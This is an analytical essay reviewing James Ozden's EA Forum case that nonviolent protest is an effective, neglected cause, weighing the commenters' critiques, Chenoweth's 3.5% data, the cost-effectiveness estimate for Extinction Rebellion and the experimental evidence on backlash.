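# James Ozden's case on the EA Forum that protest is an effective, neglected intervention

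## The argument of 2021 and the past movements it drew on

James Ozden (also written Özden), a campaigner turned researcher, argues that protest deserves more money and study than people trying to do good have given it. He set out the case in an essay of about 20,000 words, published on the Effective Altruism Forum on 28 November 2021. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with given resources. Its members tend to compare charities by what each pound achieves, and many use the Forum to publish and criticise such comparisons.

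Before writing *A case for nonviolent protest* (Ozden, 2021), Ozden had spent more than two years working for Extinction Rebellion (XR), the climate protest group that began in the UK in 2018, and for Animal Rebellion, which applied XR's tactics to animal advocacy. He warned readers that his background would bring "some degree of bias and motivated reasoning". He added that criticism of the Sunrise Movement, an American climate group, had already weakened his faith in some movements. Soon afterwards he founded Social Change Lab to study whether protest is effective.

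Ozden's readers were also biased. One commenter, Jackson, admitted that they weren't "the activist type" and had joined EA for its monkish curiosity. Another said the original title sounded like a case against violent protest, which nobody in EA was defending. Ozden agreed and renamed the post "A case for the effectiveness of protest".

### The claims and the proposal

Ozden uses "social movement" to mean a broad alliance of people who share an interest in some social change. A social movement organisation (SMO) is a named, formally organised group within a movement, such as Greenpeace within environmentalism. Civil resistance is organised nonviolent action outside normal political channels, such as demonstrations, strikes, boycotts and sit-ins. Ozden was mainly interested in SMOs that use civil resistance.

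Ozden sorted his claims by how strong he thought they were. He was confident that nonviolent protest can influence public opinion and policy, that public opinion matters a lot for policy, and that EA had paid too little attention to both. He was less confident that the best protest groups could beat the charities EA donors already supported. He based this claim on his own estimate that XR had cut emissions about 12 times as cheaply as a leading climate charity, with a range from 0.4 to 32 times. He gave a 30% chance that a two-person-year research project would find interventions better than the existing ones. He also tentatively thought that EA should put a larger share of its money into young SMOs, and that funders should back several routes to social change at once. He favored an EA "incubator" for new movements, but only on intuition.

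Ozden's confident claims could all be true even if his tentative ones are false. Protest might shift opinion quite reliably and still be a poor use of a donor's next pound. The proposal to funders rests on the tentative claims, so good evidence for the confident ones supports it only partly.

Ozden wanted more research, and perhaps early grants to social movement organisations less than a year or two old whose founders shared EA's concern with evidence. He did not want EA donors to fund Extinction Rebellion (XR), Fridays for Future or Black Lives Matter, or to move £1 million or more into social movements, and he ruled out violent groups altogether. He thought XR had stopped being a good use of donors' money by about June 2019, when it could raise what it needed from the public.

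Rose, a historian by background and one of Ozden's most careful critics, still found it hard to tell what the intervention was. He asked whether it was more protests, more mass movements, or simply more effort to change minds, which books and media campaigns can also do. Ozden replied that public opinion matters for social change, that mass movements can build public support, and that protest can be a cheap way to build both the support and the movement. Rose observed that the conclusion would matter only if Ozden was right about quite a few different things.

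Commenters also debated whether EA should support XR openly. Henry, another commenter, thought a public endorsement of XR at its height could have damaged EA's reputation. Ozden agreed, and said he had always assumed that any support would stay behind the scenes. A third commenter objected that secret funding, once exposed, would look worse than open funding. That seems right, and it means the proposal carries a reputational risk that Ozden never included in his calculations.

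### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

EAs commonly compare problems and interventions by how much is at stake, how much extra effort would help, and how little others are already doing. Ozden used these criteria as a rough guide to marginal cost-effectiveness, meaning the good done by the next pound spent rather than the average good done per pound so far.

Ozden's case for the importance of protest covered only the best groups, which he thought achieve orders of magnitude more than the average. His examples were the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, led by Martin Luther King, ACT UP in the gay rights movement, and Otpor in the Serbian revolution. Such groups can build support for a cause and shift the "Overton window", the range of policies that people treat as acceptable to discuss. For example, XR's demand for net-zero emissions by 2025 made a 2030 target sound less extreme.

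He also emphasized "trigger events", moments when an issue suddenly grips the public. Some come from outside a movement, like the footage of police killing George Floyd. Movements stage others themselves, as XR did with its first round of protests. Black Lives Matter had existed since 2013, and Ozden suggested that without such groundwork a trigger event is wasted. He called the idea plausible and said that researchers had hardly studied it.

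On timing, Ozden drew on the activist Bill Moyer's Movement Action Plan, which describes eight stages through which movements rise, seem to fail and then win. In the plan, "rebels" force the public to notice an issue and "reformers" later use that attention to change policy. Ozden concluded that funding rebels does the most good before and during a trigger event. The plan is based on theory and a few case studies. Rose doubted that any rigid eight-step model could predict messy events. Ozden conceded that the model leaves things out, but said it matched what he had seen.

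Ozden considered protest tractable because launching a movement requires little. He thought six to eight committed people, working full-time for a year, could lay the groundwork for less than £100,000. Most would need only general skills, provided that at least two had experience of designing a campaign. The budget works only at activist wages, which he put at £12,000 to £20,000 a year, so £100,000 pays five people at the top of that range or eight at the bottom. He drew these figures from the civil rights movement, the Sunrise Movement, XR and his own time at Animal Rebellion. All of these got off the ground, so the figures reflect what a successful launch cost and give little indication of how many teams spent the same and failed.

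Although protest in general was not neglected in 2021, Ozden argued that most countries had no mass movement on animal welfare, pandemic prevention, the risk of human extinction or global poverty. He also knew of no attempt by EAs to start a civil resistance group for any cause. He argued that a field with many charities could still have this gap, since Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth were already well established when XR appeared and grew so fast.

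Ozden thought money was scarcest just before a movement's launch. A group without a public profile cannot crowdfund, and the few foundations that support movements prefer established ones. Funding is much less of a problem after a successful launch. The Sunrise Movement's annual revenue, for example, grew from $50,000 to $15 million in four years.

In a 2022 article for the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Ozden took the funding argument to philanthropists. He compared XR's global organisation, with an income of about £750,000 a year, to Greenpeace International, with about £75 million. This hundredfold gap is weaker evidence of neglect than it looks, because protest groups run mostly on volunteers and their income understates their resources. XR's UK organisation had also raised about twice what it had spent by May 2019, which does not suggest that a lack of money was holding it back.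 The case for neglect has to rest on the months before launch, when money was short, and the comparison with Greenpeace does not cover those months.

Paul Engler of the Ayni Institute, which promotes support for movements, argues in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that funders stay away because they credit the lobbyists and lawyers who finish a reform, rarely know the upstart groups that began it, and fear controversy. Engler is an interested party, and Ozden himself described an Ayni report on the same theme as potentially biased. But the explanation is believable, and if it holds, the shortage of early money does not just mean that donors looked and found nothing worth funding.

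Ozden suggested animal welfare, pandemics, nuclear risk, voting reform and concern for future generations as suitable causes for protest. He left out global poverty because he thought it was familiar and hard for people in Britain to relate to. Rose found this "a bit wild", because it is much easier to feel for a malnourished child than for an abstract number of future people. Ozden said he had spent no more than 20 minutes on the list, and added that if decades of awareness had produced no popular movement against poverty, he saw little reason to expect one now. Make Poverty History, which brought huge crowds to Edinburgh in 2005, is an obvious counterexample.

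### The movements he cited

The argument's main historical example is the US civil rights movement. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Engler describes how organisers chose Birmingham, Alabama, in the spring of 1963 because they expected its police chief, Bull Connor, to respond with violence that the whole country would see. They wanted to create enough public pressure to split the segregationist establishment, and had no hope of persuading Connor himself. Shortly before, many political experts had thought serious civil rights legislation impossible because southern delegations largely controlled the Senate. A month after Birmingham made international news, President Kennedy spoke forcefully in favour of civil rights, and Lyndon Johnson signed the Civil Rights Act a little over a year after the protests.

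Ozden gave King, the Southern Christian Leadership Conference and the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee 50–70% of the credit for the Act, or alternatively credited them with bringing it forward by 10 to 20 years. He offered these figures so that others could challenge them, and said they came from a general impression from reading histories, not from empirical analysis. The sequence of events does support a large role for protest, and so does Omar Wasow's statistical study of 1960s protests, which a commenter pointed out to him. But Kennedy's assassination and Johnson's skillful handling of Congress also came between Birmingham and the signing, and we have no method for dividing the credit. It is safer to say that protest was probably necessary for an Act in 1964 than to give it a percentage.

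Ozden also listed votes for women, Indian independence, marriage equality, the struggle against apartheid and the revolutions in the former Soviet bloc as great changes that civil resistance had mostly led, but he did not work through any of them. The suffragettes of the Women's Social and Political Union, one of his examples of an SMO, also smashed windows and set fires, which makes them an awkward model for nonviolence. Britain's exhaustion after the Second World War contributed to Indian independence alongside Gandhi's campaigns. Marriage equality in the United States owed much to the courts, and Ozden used its litigation elsewhere in the essay as an example of a less controversial alternative to disruptive protest.

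Ozden called this list a "base-rate led approach", but it doesn't give the base rate a funder needs. Because the list starts from great changes, it can show only how many of them had a movement behind them. A funder needs to know how many movements, most of which nobody remembers, led to a great change. That could be one in a thousand even if nearly all great changes had a movement behind them.

### Chenoweth's data and the 3.5% threshold

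The political scientist Erica Chenoweth made the best-known attempt to count failures as well as successes. Chenoweth and Maria Stephan spent two years gathering data on 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006, and Chenoweth analysed nearly 160 variables, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Why nonviolent resistance beats violent force in effecting social, political change* (2019). According to an overview by the Commons Library, an online collection for campaigners, every campaign had a "maximalist" aim, such as bringing down a government or winning territorial independence. A campaign counted as a success only if it achieved its stated goals in full within a year of its peak, and as a direct result of its own activities.

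On that measure, nonviolent campaigns were twice as likely to succeed as violent ones. Ozden reported that about 53% of nonviolent movements succeeded, though he wrongly described all 300-odd campaigns in the data as nonviolent.

Chenoweth's 3.5% figure caught on. No campaign in the data had failed once that share of the population took part in a peak event, usually a mass demonstration. The count includes only the people present at that event, not everyone who joined in over the years or sympathised from home. In *The '3.5% rule'*, an article for BBC Future, Robson (2019) told a wide audience that movements past the threshold "have never failed to bring about change". Ozden repeated the finding in his essay but noted that Bahrain and Belarus might be recent exceptions. In his later Stanford Social Innovation Review article, he left out the note and advised funders to look for movements with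 ambitions on that scale.

Chenoweth has been more careful about the 3.5% rule. *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (Chenoweth, 2024), first published in 2020, reports that Bahrain's movement of 2011–2014 appears to have failed decisively even though more than 6% of the population took part at its peak. The rule is therefore "a tendency, rather than a law". Most successful nonviolent movements never reached 3.5%. Chenoweth also suggested that organisation, momentum and strategic leadership probably matter about as much as numbers, and often come before them. If so, a huge crowd is partly a sign that a movement was already strong, and a group that aims for the number without these other strengths should not expect the same result. Chenoweth has also warned that nobody knows whether the pattern will hold once activists deliberately aim for 3.5%.

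Ozden himself acknowledged several limits. Most of the campaigns in the dataset were trying to remove authoritarian rulers, whereas EAs mostly want policy change in democracies. The dataset left out social and economic campaigns, including the civil rights movement, his own best example. He thought the selection of campaigns probably favoured successes, and there was no comparison with lobbying or think tanks. The political scientist Alexei Anisin has criticised the selection more strongly. According to Wikipedia's article *3.5% rule*, he argues that the data omit both failed nonviolent uprisings and successful violent revolutions, and do not account for the stone-throwing and car-burning that helped some "nonviolent" campaigns to win. Chenoweth and Christopher Wiley Shay have since expanded and corrected the dataset.

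The problem of context seems the most damaging to Ozden's case. The Commons Library overview attributes the success of nonviolent campaigns partly to soldiers and officials changing sides, sometimes because their own relatives are in the crowd. Such defections may bring down a dictator, but a council deciding on a climate target doesn't face them. Kyle Matthews criticised XR in *Social movements and the (mis)use of research* for relying on the threshold despite this difference.

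XR also fell far short of the 3.5% threshold, which in the UK is more than two million people. Its first two actions drew about 1,000 and 5,000, and its protests of April 2019 drew thousands. Any effect XR had must have come about in some other way, so the threshold can't explain Ozden's main example or help a funder predict what the next movement will achieve.

### From famous successes to new movements

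Ozden had written that £100,000 could launch a new movement with "reasonable chances of success". Rose thought this was far too hopeful because most would-be movements never get going. Rose considered a base rate of 0.1% plausible, but not one above 1%.

Ozden conceded most of this in his reply. He put the chance of reaching XR's scale at 0.1–1%, and the chance of matching Animal Rebellion at closer to 10%. He guessed that Animal Rebellion had so far been 1–10% as successful as XR. He thought that trying might still be worthwhile at those odds.

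On Ozden's guesses, each attempt has a 0.1–1% chance of producing an XR and a 10% chance of producing something worth 1–10% of one, which together come to between 0.2% and 2% of an XR. If an attempt costs the full £100,000, a funder would spend between £5 million and £50 million for every XR's worth of impact. XR itself had spent about £500,000 by May 2019, so backing unknown founders costs 10 to 100 times as much per unit of impact as backing XR would have done with hindsight. That reduces his headline advantage of 12 times over a leading climate charity to between rough parity and about an eighth of the charity's cost-effectiveness. The inputs are soft and a cheaper launch would help, but the difference between picking a successful group beforehand and picking it in hindsight is large enough to determine whether funding protest beats funding the charity.

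A funder who could spot promising groups early would do better than this. One commenter asked how a funder could do that, since XR's success was clear only in retrospect. Ozden hoped research would identify the signs. He suggested clear governance, memorable branding, infrastructure built for rapid growth, and a public and an elite already somewhat sympathetic. But a representative of Giving Green, a climate charity evaluator well disposed to protest, later told him that only a small minority of protest movements really succeed, and that the evaluator had struggled to find groups it wanted to recommend in US climate policy.

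The odds also depend on what counts as success. Rose noted that feminism has won wide acceptance without achieving economic equality, so one could call it a triumph or a failure. Chenoweth's definition, with its one-year deadline, is far stricter than Ozden's standard of salience and scale, so the 53% success rate under it cannot be used as the odds of meeting Ozden's standard.

Several commenters doubted that movements cause public concern. Herbie suggested that XR might have been "riding the wave", since it grew at the same time as other climate groups and general awareness, and may have reflected the public mood more than it shaped it. Jackson asked whether organisers can create a movement from nothing or can only steer one that is already coming. Ozden thought the influence ran both ways. He maintained that XR had to some degree started or boosted the wave, but allowed that the climate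 cause might have needed its long history of public awareness first. He agreed with Jackson that it could make sense to join a rising issue and steer it, and gave pandemic preparedness and animal welfare as examples.

Ozden's essay also touched on steering a movement, though this was not its main argument. He argued that if EAs stay away, others will found the movement and may lock in bad ideas, as he thought environmentalists had with their opposition to nuclear power. This argument still applies even if concern would have risen anyway, but it requires founders who can control a crowd's agenda, which may be harder than gathering the crowd.

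Another commenter saw a tension in Ozden's claims about founders. In arguing that the work was tractable, Ozden said that launching a movement takes a handful of people and little specialist knowledge. But in arguing that nobody could easily have replaced XR, he credited its rare mix of talents and said that few teams manage a project of that size without collapsing into conflict. The claims can both be true if starting a movement is easy but starting a good one is hard, which fits the odds he gave Rose. But then the limiting factor is people who can start a good one, and a £100,000 grant does not produce them.

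Ozden had conceded that a movement with EA values "may be hard to imagine" at present. The same commenter suggested that this may be because exaggerated claims and a focus on turnout over results help movements grow, in which case a scrupulous group would lose out to a less scrupulous one. XR offers some support for this, since critics accused it of overstating the evidence that climate change will cause social collapse. When Jackson put a milder version of the worry to him, Ozden agreed that emotional appeal and strategic thinking were in tension, and said he had no clear answer.

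## The cost-effectiveness estimate for Extinction Rebellion

A funder might accept long odds on new movements if a success is valuable enough, so the decision depends heavily on how much XR achieved. Ozden spent about 25 hours estimating XR's cost-effectiveness. XR spent £503,513 in the UK from its launch in July 2018 to May 2019, and he estimated how many tonnes of CO2e each pound had kept out of the atmosphere. CO2e converts all greenhouse gases to the equivalent amount of carbon dioxide. He was between 40% and 70% confident in the results.

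### How the model works

Ozden estimated how each of four policy changes that followed XR's protests affected emissions or spending. He multiplied each estimate by XR's attribution share, the fraction of the change he credited to XR, and divided by £503,513.

Climate finance, the money Britain gives poorer countries to cut emissions and adapt to warming, is the easiest case to follow. The government budgeted £3.87 billion for 2011–16, £5.8 billion for 2016–21 and £11.6 billion for 2021–26. The first increase was about £1.9 billion and the second was £5.8 billion, so the second was roughly £3.87 billion above trend. Ozden credited XR with 1% of that, or £38.7 million. XR spent £503,513, which works out to about £77 of extra climate finance per pound.

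The 1% share of credit given to XR is a guess. Ozden imagined 100 worlds without XR and supposed that in one of them the budget would have grown only on trend. His range of 0.1% to 5% gives £7.7 to £387 per pound, in direct proportion to the share. XR rarely mentioned climate finance, and Ozden admitted he had "very little understanding" of its influence there. He compared the result with an estimate for a think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, of about $28 of clean energy research funding per dollar, but thought the research money probably did more good per pound. The XR estimate is best treated as an illustration of the method.

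The other three estimates are in tonnes of CO2e per pound. The last row shows Ozden's figures for the Clean Air Task Force (CATF), an American charity that lobbies for low-carbon technology and was then the top climate recommendation in EA.

| | Pessimistic | Realistic | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Councils moving net-zero targets from 2050 to 2030 | 0.23 | 31 | 340 |
| A tougher UK target for 2035 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 4.3 |
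| An earlier law for net zero by 2050 | 0 | 6 | 24 |
| CATF, for comparison | 0.31 | 1.09 | 3.88 |

For the council estimate, Ozden assumed that half of about 180 councils with early targets would reach net zero by 2040, ten years ahead of the national date. He gave XR 30% of the credit, with a range of 10–50%, for the emissions those councils would avoid over the ten years. The size of that saving depends on how much of their areas' emissions councils can change. The Climate Change Committee, the government's statutory adviser, thought councils directly produced only 2–5% of the emissions in their areas and had strong influence over another third. Ozden used a range of 2% to 38%, which is proportionally wider than his range for XR's share, and said he was highly unsure about it.

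The 2035 estimate concerns a commitment made in April 2021 to cut emissions by 78% from their 1990 level. The previous target was 68% by 2030, which Ozden treated as equivalent to 74% by 2035. He credited XR with 1–10% of the resulting gain of four percentage points. The 74% figure looks too low, because a straight line from 68% in 2030 to net zero in 2050 gives 76% in 2035, which would halve the gain.

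For the 2050 net-zero law, passed in June 2019, Ozden guessed there was a 5% chance that Britain would have reached net zero two years late without XR. Herbie, the commenter who thought XR might have benefited from already rising concern, replied that an earlier pledge would not necessarily lead to earlier emissions cuts, and that the difference could easily be zero. Ozden agreed that the link was unclear and called this one of his weaker estimates. He was most confident in his estimate about councils.

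### From 16 tonnes to 8

Ozden's summary gives figures for XR that don't match: 16 tonnes averted per pound, and 12 times the cost-effectiveness of CATF. Twelve times CATF's 1.09 tonnes is about 13, which is also the average of the three realistic estimates. The average of the first two is 16, so perhaps he added the third late and forgot to update the sentence. His 2022 article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review gave 13 tonnes and 12 times, which looks like a correction rather than a new result.

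The council estimate makes up 80% of the sum behind that average. Without it, the average falls to just under 4 tonnes, which is still about 3.5 times CATF's figure. Most of the headline estimate therefore depends on what councils will do by 2040 and how much of it they would have done anyway.

Averaging is also an odd way to combine the estimates, because they describe different things that XR may have achieved with the same money. Ozden saw them as several weak arguments about the same question, which would support each other if they agreed. Separate effects should be added up, which would give about 39 tonnes, but these overlap because council areas are part of the national total and the 2035 target is a step towards the 2050 one. If Britain does only what its national targets require, a council that cuts emissions early may just let somewhere else cut later. The right total could be well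 above or well below 13 tonnes.

The range of 0.4 to 32 times CATF is too narrow. It seems to come from dividing XR's pessimistic average by CATF's pessimistic figure, and XR's optimistic average by CATF's optimistic one. This works only if the two estimates are off in the same direction by a similar amount, which there is little reason to expect. If the errors are independent and roughly lognormal, the same inputs give a 90% range of about 0.1 to 140.

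Later in 2022, Social Change Lab published a revised range of 0.1 to 71 tonnes per pound, with a median of 8, which it described as its "most uncertain finding". The report's summary gives no reason for the change. If the method of averaging stayed the same and only the council estimate changed, a cut of nearly half in that estimate would explain the whole revision. Its middle value would have fallen from 31 to about 16 and its top from 340 to about 185.

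It would also explain the mismatched figures in a comment on that report, where a reader quoted Ozden as finding 16 tonnes per pound and a factor of 7 over CATF, with a range of 0.2 to 18. Dividing the new median of 8 by CATF's old 1.09 gives 7, and dividing 71 by 3.88 gives 18, so the reader had apparently combined the original tonnage with the revised ratio. The current figures to cite are 8 tonnes per pound and a factor of 7 over CATF.

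The one comparable outside estimate comes from the evaluator Giving Green. According to Ozden's article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Giving Green found that the Sunrise Movement had averted about five tons of carbon dioxide per dollar, roughly six times CATF's figure. A similar answer from a second group is reassuring, but Giving Green also started with a famous movement and had to judge the movement's share of the credit, so both estimates could easily be too high for the same reason. The article left out Ozden's earlier caveat about Sunrise.

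### How much credit XR deserves

Ozden took his questions about attribution from Founders Pledge, a charity evaluator. He asked how crowded the field was, what each group did, whether the timing fit, whether Extinction Rebellion led or followed, and whether the government would have acted anyway.

Ozden's best evidence is the timing of councils' climate emergency declarations. No British council had made one before XR launched. The first two did so in November 2018, and most followed after the big protests of April 2019. Ozden also reported that XR's mailing list grew from about 7,000 in December 2018 to 140,000 in September 2019. Places with strong XR groups, such as Bristol, tended to pledge early, though he noted that places more concerned about the environment will also have more activists.

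Ozden also spoke to two civil servants, one in the department responsible for climate policy. Both were confident that XR had made the government's climate work more ambitious. One said that after the April protests the department had commissioned an internal report on how hard it would be to meet XR's demand of net zero by 2025. This is good evidence that officials noticed XR, but much weaker evidence that XR influenced the 2035 target or climate finance, because neither official had worked directly on the policies in the model.

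At about the same time, the share of Britons naming the environment among the country's top three issues rose from 17% before the April protests to 29% immediately after, according to Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026). The fund pays for climate protest and owes its existence to XR's success, so it has an interest in the result. The rise seems real, but Greta Thunberg visited London and the BBC broadcast a David Attenborough documentary on climate change during the same protests, and a before-and-after poll cannot separate the effects of these events from those of the protests.

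Thunberg had begun her school strike in August 2018, and by March 2019 the strikes had drawn 1.4 million people worldwide. In October 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, had published its alarming report on 1.5°C of warming. Ozden acknowledged both, but argued that XR had started growing before the mass strikes and gave adults a movement to join, since the strikers were mostly under 18. However, Frea, in *Councils need to be brave on net-zero*, credits XR and the school strikers together with getting more than 80% of local authorities to recognise the emergency, partly by packing council chambers. Frea, a councillor who founded Climate Emergency UK, is sympathetic to the protesters but well placed to observe their influence. This account supports a large role for protest in the council pledges, but it doesn't show how to split the credit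 between the two groups, so Ozden's 30% for XR alone may be generous or about right.

The case for crediting XR with the 2050 law is weaker. In mid-October 2018, just after the IPCC report and about two weeks before XR's first action, the government asked the Climate Change Committee for advice on a net-zero date. The committee recommended 2050 the following May, and the law passed in June. Ozden allowed that the policy might already have been under way, but he assumed that without XR such targets might have come two to four years later. Given the October request, the protests more likely made the law easier to pass than brought it forward by years.

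COP26, the UN climate conference that Britain hosted in November 2021, is the obvious rival explanation for the 2035 target. Ozden pointed out that a host has a strong reason to announce something impressive beforehand. But Britain was confirmed as host only in September 2019, so the conference explains little about the 2050 law or the first wave of council pledges.

Ozden also relied on XR's demands being unique. He wrote that before XR "no one was advocating for a climate emergency declaration", and gave it more than 80% of the credit for the UK's declaration. The quoted claim is wrong as worded, because Darebin, a council in Melbourne, declared a climate emergency in December 2016, and a few American local governments did the same before XR launched. A narrower claim, that no prominent group in Britain was pushing for a declaration, may well be true and would be enough to support crediting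 XR with the UK's declaration. It gives much less support for crediting XR with declarations abroad, because the idea was already spreading without it.

The national declaration of May 2019 is probably XR's clearest success. Parliament made it in a motion with no legal force, and Ozden rightly did not credit it with any tonnes of avoided emissions. The model is therefore mismatched, since the effect on emissions is hardest to find in the cases where XR's influence is clearest.

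### Whether the targets have lasted

All three carbon estimates depend on targets staying in place for decades. The national framework still seemed to be in place in spring 2026, since in March the University of Edinburgh Business School (2026) described the Climate Change Committee as the statutory body advising on how to reach net zero. But the political consensus behind the framework has gone. In October 2025 the Conservatives, whose government had put the 2050 target into law, promised to repeal the Climate Change Act, which contains that target.

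Councils can drop their pledges more easily, because no law binds them to a 2030 date. Durham County Council rescinded its climate emergency declaration in July 2025, soon after Reform UK won control of it. One council makes little difference to the total, but elections can undo a pledge long before it has saved much carbon. The assumption that half of the councils would reach net zero by 2040, which Ozden called "slightly pessimistic", now looks optimistic.

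### Guesswork and missing costs

Herbie's main complaint was that the estimates relied too heavily on guesses about what would have happened without XR. Ozden replied that he wouldn't use them to allocate tens of millions of pounds, but thought they justified more research. This seems a fair defence of his modest 2021 proposal. It is a weaker defence of the 2022 article, which told philanthropists that XR outperformed CATF by a factor of 12 and gave no range, though it did say that the analysis was inconclusive and often involved subjective assumptions.

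After reading *The Scout Mindset*, a book about motivated reasoning, Ozden noticed that he had been asking whether he *could* believe favourable evidence, not whether he *had* to. He tried to correct for this bias by sharply cutting the shares he attributed to XR. That is to his credit, but it also shows how much the shares could change without any new facts.

He also told Herbie that the case rested on four independent estimates that all supported the same conclusion. The estimates are not very independent, because one person chose all the attribution shares and every estimate depends on XR having raised public concern in the same few months. If most of that rise would have happened without XR, all four estimates are too high.

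Another commenter doubted that anyone could be more than 95% sure that XR had reduced emissions at all, as the positive "pessimistic" figures seemed to imply. Before the project, Ozden had thought XR's effect might be negative overall, and he told Herbie that the analysis had persuaded him it was probably good. But the model could not have produced a negative answer, because Ozden gave XR a positive share of policies he assumed were beneficial and left out possible harms, such as fatalism and hostility to climate activism. The model is therefore not evidence that XR did more good than harm, though Ozden may be right that it did.

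The model also leaves out the cost of volunteers' time, although XR ran mainly on unpaid work. If 1,000 volunteers gave ten hours a week for 40 weeks, their labour would be worth £3.2 million at £8 an hour, roughly the minimum wage at the time. That is more than six times what XR spent, and counting all of it would cut the factor of 12 to less than 2. Ozden answered that most volunteers lacked the skills for technical climate policy and would otherwise have done something less useful, or nothing. That is a good reason not to count the full amount, but some volunteers were presumably talented people with other options.

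Policing costs may matter more. The Metropolitan Police put the cost of the April 2019 protests at about £16 million, some 30 times XR's spending over the whole period. The force would have paid many of those officers anyway, so the real loss was the other work they would have done. A donor who cares only about their own budget can ignore this, but effective altruists usually want to count costs whoever bears them. Including even a quarter of the £16 million would lower the original estimate for XR from 13 tonnes per pound to about 1.5, close to CATF's figure.

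Finally, the estimate counts XR's costs only up to May 2019 but includes benefits from after that date. The 2035 target came almost two years later, after XR had organised and paid for further large protests. If those protests helped to win the target, the estimate should include their cost. Otherwise, XR's share of the credit depends entirely on the earlier protests, which were two years old by then.

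### The next pound and the next movement

One commenter pointed out that Ozden had compared XR's average cost-effectiveness with a charity's marginal cost-effectiveness. XR's 13 tonnes is an average over everything it spent, including the cost of its launch. The commenter doubted that 10% more funding would have brought 10% more impact, since much of XR's effect came from volunteers whose numbers did not depend on its budget.

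XR's surplus in May 2019 supports this, since another donation that month would mostly have sat in the bank. Ozden wanted to fund movements earlier than that, and the first £50,000 given to XR may have done far more than average. But the model doesn't estimate the effect of early donations, and XR might have launched without them.

The value of extra money to XR can also change again. In *How effective are protests?*, a blog post about his magazine article, Ozden recalled that XR had since run out of money and lost 200 paid volunteers, which severely reduced its impact. Extra money would therefore have been more useful then than in May 2019. He also conceded there that a group with less money than its peers isn't necessarily underfunded, because money may not be what limits it.

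Another problem is that Ozden chose XR after it had succeeded. He assumed that other highly effective groups would come within a factor of ten of its cost-effectiveness. Even if they do, under the revised factor of 7, a group at the bottom of that range would be slightly less cost-effective than CATF. New groups may also fail. After allowing for the 10- to 100-fold extra cost of backing unknown founders, the average new movement would be 7% to 70% as cost-effective as CATF.

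Ozden's answer is hits-based giving, which he compares to venture capital: funding many projects that will probably fail because a few large successes could make up for the failures. But the 7% to 70% range already includes the rare successes, so a larger portfolio would make the result more predictable without raising the average. To beat CATF, a funder would have to pick movements better than chance, or find one whose success would be worth much more than XR's. Ozden wrote in the same post that it was not yet obvious how to predict which movements would succeed. He was not sure that any climate or animal group was then an outstanding place to give, and thought that training, incubators and research were safer options.

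## Experiments, surveys and natural experiments on support and backlash

A new movement could fail to grow, and it could also do harm by turning people against its own cause. Henry, the commenter who worried about EA's reputation, pointed out that XR was the second most disliked group on a YouGov list of well-known British charities, with 38% of people disliking it. Only the far-right English Defence League was more disliked. Ozden had credited XR with council pledges partly because of its "huge popularity", which made Henry suspicious of the estimate.

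Ozden replied that he should have written "fame". He said people inside XR often told each other that it didn't matter whether the public liked them. They wanted more people to worry about climate change, support government action or protest. He cited YouGov's polling on rising environmental concern, and Henry agreed that it was "pretty compelling".

Ozden is right that people can dislike a group and still support its cause, but that dislike could hurt a donor whose links to the group become public.

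A protest backfires, in the sense that matters for its cause, when it reduces support for that cause or for the protesters' policy goals. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, add that protest could also do harm by turning the public against the wider movement, making policy worse or provoking repression. Most of the evidence concerns public opinion, so it can rule out only some of these harms.

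### Experiments on voters and politicians

Ozden relied heavily on an experiment in Dylan Bugden's *Does Climate Protest Work?* (2020). Bugden described climate protests to some of 1,421 Americans and compared their support for the climate movement with that of a control group. Peaceful marches raised support among Democrats and independents, while civil disobedience raised it only among Democrats. The gains came from people who were already most certain that humans cause climate change. Bugden detected no effect among Republicans, and Ozden repeated the paper's description of this as a "no-risk" scenario.

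That description is too strong. If a third of the sample were Republicans and Bugden split them evenly between the control group and three kinds of protest, each comparison would have about 120 people on each side. Even an estimate of exactly zero would then be compatible with a drop in support of a quarter of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people's answers vary. A backlash of that size would matter, since Social Change Lab later treated a change less than a third as large as worth reporting.

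Bugden's participants also read a single neutral description, whereas many people outside a study learn about a protest from a hostile newspaper or by sitting in the traffic it causes. Berglund and colleagues found that the *Daily Mail* used the word "eco-zealots" in 792 of 2,506 articles mentioning Just Stop Oil, a British group that campaigned against new oil and gas licences.

Later experiments have produced conflicting results on whether disruption backfires. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports that tactics such as blocking public transport and damaging infrastructure reduced support for the activists and for policies such as a carbon tax, and made people less willing to join the climate movement. These effects were larger for more extreme protests.

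By contrast, a survey experiment by Joly, of the Freie Universität Berlin, found that people disliked mass obstruction but did not become significantly less supportive of the activists' goals. Nylund and colleagues got a similar result from 178 Australian psychology students and 511 people in the UK, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *the backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025). Some participants read about a peaceful rally with placards, and others about activists who blockaded and spray-painted a property. Reading about the more extreme protest put people off the activists, but the researchers found no evidence that it reduced support for climate action.

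These results conflict less than they seem to. Even if Nylund and colleagues had split their British sample into just two groups, they could have missed a fall of about 0.17 standard deviations. The safest reading is that disruption regularly makes a group less popular, and that very extreme tactics can also reduce support for its cause. Ozden ruled out violence, but the experiments disagree about tactics as disruptive as blockades and property damage.

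Ozden also cited an experiment by Ruud Wouters and Stefaan Walgrave (2017), who showed Belgian politicians news reports about protests. He said the study reached 65% of the country's elected politicians, which would be unusually high for a study of this kind. The protests affected how important the politicians thought the issue was, their position on it and what they said they would do about it. Ozden later estimated from a graph that the effect was about 0.4 points on a ten-point scale. The politicians knew they were in a study, and their stated intentions may not match how they would vote.

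Large crowds and a united message persuaded these politicians most, but Just Stop Oil often put only one or two people on each motorway gantry. Berglund and colleagues found that in April 2023 such small actions overshadowed an XR march in the press, even though the march had at least a hundred times as many people as Just Stop Oil's largest protest. If politicians respond mainly to numbers and unity, the protests that get the most press may not be the ones that persuade them.

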